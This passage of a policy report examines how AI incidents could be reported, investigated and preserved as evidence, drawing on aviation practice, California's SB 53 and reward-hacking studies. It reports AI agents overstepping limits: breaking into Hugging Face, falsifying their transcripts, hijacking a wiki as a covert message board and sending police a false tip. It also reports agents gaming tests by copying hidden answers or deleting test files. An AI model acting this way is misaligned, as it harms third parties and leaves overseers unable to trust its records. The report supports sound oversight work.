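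Including near misses would cover the warning signs of May and June. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a similar definition that includes events that could have caused harm but did not. But Anthropic's first scan of its own transcripts flagged 9.2 million, and no agency could investigate more than a tiny fraction of such cases. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. A workable rule might require a short report when a model gets past a control meant to contain it, and reserve full investigations for the few cases that suggest a new or repeated danger.

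GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company running it, which would help with detection. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had carried a reliable identifier, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI immediately. But agents evading detection might remove their identifiers, so these would have to be hard to remove or forge.

The brief's recommendations also include a trial of "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give developers some legal protection if they report early and candidly. Similarly, in aviation, people who promptly report their own near misses can usually avoid punishment. The case for safe harbor in AI would become stronger if Congress followed Senator Josh Hawley's suggestion to make developers criminally liable for hacking by their agents. But safe harbor would also become harder to defend politically, because a company could avoid penalties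 for a serious failure by reporting it first. Limiting the protection to near misses would reduce that problem.

An older proposal, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), has a stricter deadline and would require developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no national security risk. An incident would be any event that weakened a claim in that argument. For example, if the developer had claimed that the model could not help an amateur find and exploit software flaws, the developer would have to report any instance of it doing so, even if the attack failed.

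This definition suits new kinds of failure better than a count of deaths or dollars, but it depends on how well the developer has written its argument. A developer that made few specific claims would have few incidents to report, so the agency would need to review the argument before relying on it. Ortega limits the scheme to publicly released models, while suggesting that it could in principle extend to internal ones. Without that extension, the scheme would have missed the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

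Ortega's proposed agency would have much stronger powers than the NTSB. It could question the model extensively, get some access to its inner workings, and read the developer's documents and test results. After finding the cause, it could order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards. But an agency that can impose new rules has a stake in whether those rules work, which is one reason the United States separates the NTSB from the FAA. Ortega's agency might be reluctant to find that its own earlier order had contributed to an accident.

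Dixon and Frase (2024) recommended an independent agency that would find the root causes of AI incidents and make safety recommendations. Their report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, was titled *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. It proposed that the agency work alongside mandatory reporting by companies, voluntary reporting by individuals and groups, and reporting by the public. Their study of healthcare had shown that voluntary reporting alone missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

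Reports from the public could help with faults that outsiders can see, such as GPT-4o's flattery. California already accepts such reports through the confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But the public can't see what happens inside a developer's test environment, so mandatory reports would matter most for models used only internally.

CSET's proposal and the review board in the November 2026 bill come closest to an investigation board. Even if Congress created such a board, the president could probably dismiss its members, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the protections that had kept presidents from dismissing the heads of independent agencies at will. A board that depended on the White House could struggle to criticise a developer the president favoured.

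Neither these three proposals nor METR's set a clear deadline for explaining an incident. Ortega's 24-hour deadline applies only to notification, Dixon and Frase ask companies to report "in a timely manner", and GovAI's seven recommendations include no timetable.

Investigators who must name a cause by a fixed date may settle for the first plausible one, as Anthropic did when it initially blamed an operational failure. The aviation rules avoid this by setting a firm deadline only for the preliminary report. A similar rule seems feasible for AI, since METR published its narrow inquiry 28 days after arriving at OpenAI. A deadline for handing evidence to investigators would probably help more than a deadline for naming the cause.

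### Can the rules keep up?

Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, raised a version of this report's central objection at the December hearing. According to Johnson, he asked how effective a regulation could be if Congress took two or three years to develop it and the technology looked entirely different by the time the regulation took effect.

SB 53 gives him some support. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and less than ten months later it failed to cover the best-known AI incident so far. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that he thought his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down.

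The history of SB 53 suggests that the problem was where lawmakers set the reporting threshold, and a faster legislature might have set it in the same place. They named loss of control in the law but required a report only if it caused death or injury. A rule that applied to any serious loss of control would have covered OpenAI's agents in 2026 and would probably also cover quite different models in 2030. The law's more technical limits, such as the amount of computing power that defines a "frontier model", may become outdated sooner. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review that definition every year, along with the definitions of the developers the law covers, but not the definition of a critical safety incident.

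California has tried to correct this in less time than Burlison's two to three years. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

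The agencies published their recommendations two months later. They include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and verification, and state authority to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would still have to pass them. A duty to verify safety throughout a model's development might prevent some incidents, but it would not require anyone to explain those that still happen.

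Three US House members from both parties published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. The act would require companies to publish and enforce safety frameworks, disclose how they use AI in their own research, and set up channels for working with the government and outside researchers on safety. Those channels could make it easier to start an inquiry, though Johnson does not list an investigation board among the bill's provisions.

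Companies can also share lessons without waiting for a law. Several large developers have agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the details of how they use the agreement were unclear. The forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for timely notification of the people who can act on a risk. Such sharing can warn a competitor about a flaw within days, but it does not give the public an independent account of how the flaw arose.

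### Keeping evidence after a model's retirement

Whether investigators can continue after a model's retirement depends on what the developer has kept.

Investigators who have a model's weights can rerun it on the same task, changing one detail at a time to see what affects its behaviour. Because models usually choose their output partly at random, a rerun may go differently from the original, so these tests show only what the model tends to do. To learn what happened in the incident, investigators need logs of the instructions, the model's actions and the responses of the systems it used.

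Logs alone can show, for example, that a model stopped an attack, but not whether it would do so again. Anthropic could answer that question about its internal-only model because it had kept both the weights and the transcripts.

Investigators also need a record of the test environment, including its network settings, tools and scoring software. An investigator who had the weights and transcripts from Anthropic's access incidents but not the network settings might have concluded that the models had broken out of a sealed system. They might then have recommended stronger containment, when the problem was a configuration error.

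Findings about training also require evidence such as training data, reward settings and earlier versions of the model. Nobody could have worked out OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy from the final weights alone. A law that only required developers to keep the weights of released models would mainly help preserve findings about specific versions, which lose their value soonest.

If a developer removes sensitive information from a safety document that SB 53 requires it to publish, it must keep the full version for five years. The EU code asks developers to keep the documentation they gather on serious incidents for at least five years. Both periods are longer than any investigation described here, but neither rule clearly requires a developer to keep a working copy of the model or its test environment.

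Anthropic's voluntary commitment is broader on model weights. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. That may not cover every early version used in testing, such as the one involved in the January access incident. OpenAI encrypted and kept the main model from the Hugging Face intrusion, but that decision applied only to that model.

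Customer logs may be deleted much sooner. In 2025, OpenAI's standard practice was to delete records of API requests after 30 days unless the law required it to keep them. Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, and had the evidence because the tip came from its own test. If a customer's agent had sent the tip through a service with 30-day deletion, the developer's record could have been gone by then, and investigators would have needed the customer to have kept one.

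Keeping every log indefinitely would solve this but seriously compromise privacy, since many logs contain people's private conversations. A developer could stop deleting relevant records once it detects an incident, but if the incident took a long time to surface, the records may already be gone. Developers have less excuse for not keeping records of their own tests, which usually involve no customer data and are where the most serious incidents have happened. GovAI recommends that governments specify which data developers must preserve. A rule could reasonably require developers to keep complete records of internal tests for several years and allow shorter periods for customers' conversations.

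After an aviation accident, the operator must preserve the wreckage, recordings and records until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them, rather than for a fixed period. An equivalent rule for AI would let a developer retire a model on schedule as long as it kept a copy until the board no longer needed it. The copy would need strong protection, because thieves might want a model proven able to break into other companies' systems. Investigators could run it on an isolated system under the developer's supervision.

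The emergency shutdown powers in the FRONTIER bill and California's recommendations make such a rule more urgent, because a company could comply with a shutdown order by deleting the evidence. An order to shut down a dangerous model should require the developer to preserve the model and the records of what it did.

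## Which findings went out of date and which did not

In most of the cases, someone had fixed or replaced the thing that failed before investigators published their full report. Times in the table are counted from the event, except for Autopilot (from the day NHTSA opened its case) and Log4j (from the month the flaw became public).

| Case | First facts from investigators | Full report | Fixed or replaced by then | Findings that still applied | Longest delay |
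|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska Airlines door plug | 32 days | 17.6 months | The missing bolts | Boeing's instructions and training, FAA oversight | Analysis |
| Washington collision | 41 days | 12 months | One stretch of helicopter route | Route design rules, reliance on visual separation, lack of ADS-B In | Analysis |
| Tesla Autopilot | 10 months | 32 months | Many software versions | Drivers could pass the attention check without watching the road | Analysis |
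| Log4j | None before the full report | 7 months | The flaw, in new copies | Unpatched copies would stay in use for years | Analysis |
| Microsoft Exchange Online | None before the full report | 10 to 11 months | The stolen key | Inadequate security culture | Analysis |
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 5 days | 8 days | The faulty update | Training on user ratings, no launch test for sycophancy | Analysis |
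| Hugging Face intrusion | 10 days | 46 days | The main model, which OpenAI had shut down | Training that rewarded getting round restrictions | Access |
| Anthropic's earliest April access incident | At least 3 months | At least 4 months (Anthropic's own) | The newest flagship, three or four times | Biased reasoning and recklessness, in a weaker form | Detection |

Most of the findings that went out of date concerned a single part, route or version, while most of those that lasted concerned a method, a safeguard or an organisation. Log4j is a partial exception, because a finding about specific versions stayed useful as long as people kept running them. There are only eight cases, and some are well known because they exposed wider failings, so the pattern may be weaker in ordinary incidents.

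The transport investigators and the CSRB spent most of their time on analysis. In the two agent cases, most of the time passed before the incident was found or the evidence was obtained. Anthropic took at least 84 days to start looking for its earliest April incident and about one day to find it. At OpenAI, if METR's access delay is counted until it received the larger set of transcripts, access took 25 of the 46 days and analysis took only four.

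Notification was quick in both cases because the companies chose to publish, but it can take much longer. Moody (2026) reported on the news site Techdirt that OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. By 26 May, some were imitating the site's administrator. The public learned of this only in early September, though OpenAI seems to have known for months. A rapid-response team could not have shortened that delay unless OpenAI had told it about the incident.

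### The argument that late findings mislead

If an investigation outlasts the model it examines, its findings describe one that most people no longer use. Readers will still apply those findings to the model now on sale, where they may overstate or understate the risk. A report of a serious fault could put people off a successor that no longer has it, and could lead the developer to spend months fixing a problem it has already solved. False reassurance would be worse. If investigators found that a model could not break into a company's network, readers might believe the same of a successor with much stronger hacking skills.

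Safeguards change as well. A board that tested a model without the filters and monitors used with its successor would learn little about the danger to the successor's users. Even a correct explanation of the cause could be out of date if the developer had since changed how it trains its models.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) make a version of this argument about academic research. They warn that people may read a result about an old, weak model as a statement about what AI can do today.

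The problem could also get worse. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before. Faster development does not necessarily mean more frequent releases, but if the interval between flagships also halved, a 12-month investigation would finish about ten models behind instead of five.

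### The argument that causes outlast versions

A new model has new weights, but the people who trained it, their methods and the pressures on them may be much the same as before. On this view, a withdrawn model is still useful evidence about the company that made it, because the company continues to make models.

OpenAI's two incidents give this argument some support. In both, training rewarded something the company did not want: flattery in 2025 and getting round restrictions in 2026. Staff also noticed warning signs both times, but the company went ahead with the launch in 2025 and the hacking test in 2026. A board that had examined the first incident properly might have asked who had authority to stop work when staff had doubts, and the answer could have mattered in the second incident, 14 months later.

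Two incidents are too few to establish a habit, and OpenAI had promised after the first that concerns about behaviour could block a launch. But an investigator would notice the similarity between the incidents only by looking beyond the individual models.

In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the government must evaluate systemic failures with a view to regulation. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that in a lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion, a legal group wants a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. Such an order could cover future models as well as those involved in the intrusion. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

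The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about how a model behaves and the other about why. The hard cases are failures caused by both the model and its surroundings.

### Reward hacking in successive models

Reward hacking is a useful test of both arguments because researchers have measured it in many successive models. A model reward hacks when it games the measure of success instead of doing the task, for example by copying a hidden answer or changing the test so that wrong code passes.

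The most detailed comparison comes from *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. They examined 3,810 recorded runs, drawn from five sets of tests, in which a model had passed a task. An AI judge read each run and counted it as reward hacking only if there was evidence that the model had knowingly used an illegitimate method that affected its grade. A second AI judge then challenged the first judge's verdict. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs by hand. They agreed with each other on 31, and the AI judges gave the same verdict on all 31.

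The largest changes were on SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding tasks taken from real software projects. The rates below cover only tasks the models passed.

| Model | Release | Tasks with confirmed reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 12 of 49 (24%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | 4 of 36 (11%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 2 of 104 (2%) |
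| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 71 of 104 (68%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 0 of 96 (0%) |

The rates at which models gamed tasks changed faster than most boards could investigate. Fable 5 came out 54 days after Opus 4.7 and gamed three times as many tasks. GPT-6 Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol and gamed none. If a board had spent a year investigating GPT-5.1 from the day of its release, it would have reported in November 2026 without covering the rise or the fall in these rates.

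The results also show that a fault can persist from one model to the next. Opus 4.7 gamed 12 of the tasks in its comparison with Fable 5, and Fable 5 gamed 11 of the same 12, plus 25 more. In many of these cases, the test makers had left the solution in the project's git history, the record of changes to its code, and the models found and copied it. Most of the later fall in gaming came from this category. Across all five sets of tests, cases of copying from git history fell from 33 with Fable 5 to seven with Fable 5.1, and from 84 with GPT-5.6 Sol to one with GPT-6 Astra.

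Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment, because they used existing records and the models did not all have the same access to the git history or the internet. The newest models also passed fewer of the tasks that could be gamed. That explains only a small part of the fall at Anthropic, since Fable 5 had gamed 24 of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

The reason for the fall determines which findings would have lasted. If the newer models couldn't reach the answers, the fault was in the test environment, and a finding about it would have applied to every model tested there. If Anthropic had changed its training, a finding about how it trained Fable 5 could have been out of date within 12 weeks.

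Changes on the other tests were often smaller and sometimes went the other way. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the rate rose from 1.5% for Fable 5 to 3.0% for Fable 5.1, which is consistent with a difference of a single task. OpenAI's rate on the same tests rose from 1.3% for GPT-5.5 to 12.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

### Failures that disappear in one test and appear in another

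*EvilGenie*, an earlier comparison by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), gave models 154 hard programming problems in a workspace where they could easily reward hack by reading or editing the test files. A revision in May 2026 added models as recent as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Across all developers, reward hacking did not change significantly over time. It fell among Anthropic's reasoning models from an unusually high rate in Claude Sonnet 3.7. But the researchers warn that the behaviour may only have moved to harder problems, since models reward hack less on problems they can solve.

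One fault in that study appeared only in Google's coding agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes deleted the test files after solving the problem. The researchers think Google had trained it to clean up its own files. A finding that Gemini deletes test files would soon go out of date, but a finding about training a model to delete files without checking whose they are could help any developer.

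A model can also do well on one test and badly on another. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found reward hacking rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The high rates for Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 show how little we can infer about later models from a clean result, even one that might have suggested Anthropic had solved the problem by late 2025. Those high rates came from a different test, so they do not prove that the fault came back. Luo and colleagues cite a sharper contrast in METR's tests of OpenAI's o3, which reward hacked in 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another.

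The number of releases since an incident is therefore a poor measure of whether a finding still holds. Investigators need to repeat the test on the current model under the same conditions, as Anthropic did with its Mythos 5 incident. Without a repeated test, it is hard to tell how much sycophancy has changed since GPT-4o.

### Research on superseded models

Academic research has the same timing problem as accident investigation, and researchers have measured it on a large scale.

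Gringras and Salahshoor used an AI model to sort 112,303 papers and found 18,574 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education or science. They used a general index of AI capability to compare the models in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

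Most papers do not give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to estimate it. Among the 746 that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The abstracts may be a bigger problem than the old models, since an estimated 52.5% contained conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, mapped 11,628 publications. The average time between the release of the newest model in a study and the study's publication grew from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. For randomised trials, the most rigorous type of study, the median was 21 months, almost the same as the NTSB's 2020 average for an investigation.

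Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that randomised trials tested older models more because of which models researchers chose than because the research was slow. About 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints (papers posted before peer review). Among studies of families still receiving updates, randomised trials tested models no older than other studies did. That comparison includes only 22 trials, so it can't rule out some effect from slow research.

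The researchers suggest designing trials so that a newer model can replace the original. An investigation board can't choose which model causes an accident, but it could turn the incident into a repeatable test, run that test on each new model during the investigation, and publish all the results.

Retirement usually comes later. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of models in 5,242 biomedical papers. Only 2.9% were of models that the developer had already retired when the paper came out, but 42% were of models that were already retired or had a retirement date within two years of publication. Most findings therefore reach readers while the model is still available, though other researchers may have little time to check them.

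*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies, 35 of which included a model family that already had a public successor. Only seven identified the exact version tested, and three clearly repeated some of their tests on a newer model. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so these counts don't show how common the problem is.

Iacono also proposes judging the age of each claim separately. Claims about what a model can do, how it ranks or which requests it refuses may go out of date quickly. Patterns of error can persist even when scores change, and effects on people and institutions often last longer. Nobody has tested whether this approach predicts when findings go out of date, but it fits the cases fairly well. For example, NHTSA's finding that drivers stopped paying attention outlasted its figures for individual versions of Autopilot.

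The scheme leaves out findings that something has not happened. Such findings went out of date in both the CSRB's review of Log4j and METR's assessment of Opus 4.6.

### METR's 44 incidents

Investigators can avoid depending on one model by studying many incidents together. METR did this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It collected 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions.

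METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives the sources:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies shared | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared incidents anonymously | 2 |

In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to deceive someone or conceal what it had done. In five, the deception could have fooled the user even on closer review.

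These numbers can't show which company has the safest agents. METR gives no full count for each company, and Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes. METR also included only the most interesting cases from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Companies may have missed worse incidents or not reported them.

The collection is more useful for finding patterns. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to finish it. The Hugging Face intrusion in July happened during a test with many tasks that no model had solved. It fitted this pattern, although the models were different from those METR had assessed in the spring.

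METR found that none of the 44 incidents involved an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing evidence from its logs, so it thought routine monitoring could catch them all. That conclusion held up less well after the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case, because investigators could no longer assume that an agent's records were accurate.

### The limits of class-wide studies

A study of a whole class of incidents depends on the quality of the records it compares. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that databases and laws define an AI incident differently, with some including near misses and others requiring actual harm. There is also no agreed rule on whether repeated failures of the same kind are one incident or many, so two databases could give different totals for the same events.

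Automatic monitoring can bias the records too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A board that relied only on developers' monitoring might miss the kinds of failure that monitors are worst at detecting.

The categories can also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that categories based on the technology in use before today's language models would now put most incidents under "other". But changing the categories makes it harder to compare old incidents with new ones. Luo and colleagues had more success with categories based on how a model gamed a test. Most new ways of gaming a test fitted the existing categories, and the researchers could add others without changing their basic rules for judging a run.

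The main drawback of a class-wide study is that collecting enough comparable cases may take years, as it did for Autopilot, while people affected by one incident wait for an answer about theirs. AI researchers can often avoid this delay by testing many models at once instead of waiting for accidents. Luo and colleagues published in September 2026 and could include two flagship models released that same month because they used records of tests. Studies of harm to real users would still take longer.

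Sidhu and colleagues propose a common reporting template, which would make later comparisons easier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who took part in METR's inquiry at OpenAI, makes a related case for publishing the evidence behind outside investigations. Cotra argues that AI companies learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, and that they need enough detail to try a method on their own systems. That detail would also help investigators repeat an old test on a new model. Trade secrets limit how much investigators can publish, and METR's report on the Hugging Face intrusion described its methods but left out the instructions METR gave its AI assistant.

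### What each remedy can deliver

| Remedy | What it can deliver | When | Delay it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary report | Established facts without a cause | 32 to 41 days in the US aviation cases, 10 days for OpenAI's own account | The public's wait for analysis |
| Urgent recommendation | A specific action against a continuing danger | 41 days in the Washington case, 8.5 months in the Learjet case | The wait for analysis before acting |
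| Rapid-response team | An outside account of what happened | 28 days after METR arrived at OpenAI | Access |
| Class-wide study | Faults that several models or companies share | Within a month of the newest model's release (Luo and colleagues), 32 months for Autopilot | Detection, if companies then search for similar incidents |
| Hazard analysis done in advance | A map of the system and the ways it could fail | Before an incident | Access and analysis |

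The main risk of a preliminary report is that readers may use it to construct a false account of what happened, though the Air India case suggests that publishing nothing would not prevent this. In an AI case, a board would also need to stop readers from applying the facts to the wrong model. Iacono's advice for academic papers would help here. A statement that a named version did something on a given date stays true after the company replaces the model, but "the company's AI does this" may not.

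An urgent recommendation may fix the wrong thing. Luo and colleagues ran into a small example of this when they tried to repair three faulty tests. In one, they removed the solution from the git history, and a replay of the recorded exploit failed as intended. But another copy of the solution was still in the environment, and one of seven new attempts found it. After they removed that copy, none of the new attempts got the answer.

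A board that had recommended only blocking the first route would have left the danger in place. Boards can reduce this risk by recommending a result, such as making the answer unreachable, and asking for new tests to confirm it. A developer can usually reverse a software change if later evidence shows it was unnecessary. Withdrawing a widely used model would be much more disruptive, so a board would need stronger evidence to recommend it.

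A permanent rapid-response team would have to pay skilled investigators even when there was no major incident, though they would probably have plenty to do. METR's list shows that lesser incidents are common enough to study, and the team could repeat old tests on new models between emergencies. The team might also depend on the company for access, as METR did at OpenAI, and that problem is harder to solve without agreed terms or legal powers. Rapid response works best as the start of a longer investigation, with the later stages aimed at findings that can still apply when they are published.

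### Hazard analysis prepared in advance

Investigators could save time if they already had a description of how the company's systems, staff and safeguards were supposed to work together. One way to prepare this is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation, rail and other dangerous industries. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied it to an AI agent doing research inside an AI company.

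STPA has four steps. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which conditions could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of everything that controls part of the system, including people, teams and software. Next, they ask whether each instruction or action in the diagram could be dangerous if it is omitted, done wrongly, done at the wrong time, or continued for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out why each of those failures might happen.

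A safety team might wait too long to shut down an agent that was trying to steal data. Mylius lists possible reasons, including pressure to finish research quickly and security staff who lack the authority to stop the work. These reasons do not depend on a particular model, so the analysis could remain useful after several releases.

A related method, CAST, uses the same kind of diagram to investigate accidents. Mylius argues that investigators could start a CAST inquiry quickly if the company had already completed an STPA. At OpenAI, METR might have learned from such a diagram on the first day which records existed and who could provide them. But this benefit is still a prediction, because Mylius gives no example of an AI inquiry that started faster this way.

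Some of the dangers in Mylius's 2025 analysis resemble what happened at OpenAI ten months later. Its hazards included an agent creating unauthorised communication channels, and in one scenario an agent stored information in files to get round memory resets. In 2026 OpenAI's agents used improvised message boards, and staff let a hacking test continue after a security alert. The resemblance does not prove that STPA would have prevented the intrusion. Mylius took the hazards from an assumed list and analysed only one of them, data theft, in detail.

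The main objection is that STPA takes too much staff time for companies that release models every few months. Mylius replies that companies can start with the most serious dangers and reuse much of the work for later models. At Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found faults, and doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is only modest evidence about frontier AI, because the pilot concerned the reliability of an online service and the estimate was made in hindsight.

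OpenAI and Anthropic each release about two flagship models in five months. A company would need to update the diagram whenever it changed its safeguards, tools or staff responsibilities. Otherwise, investigators would start with an outdated picture of the system. Mylius suggests a small trial first, in which one or two people analyse a single threat, record how long it takes and compare the dangers they find with those the company already knew about.
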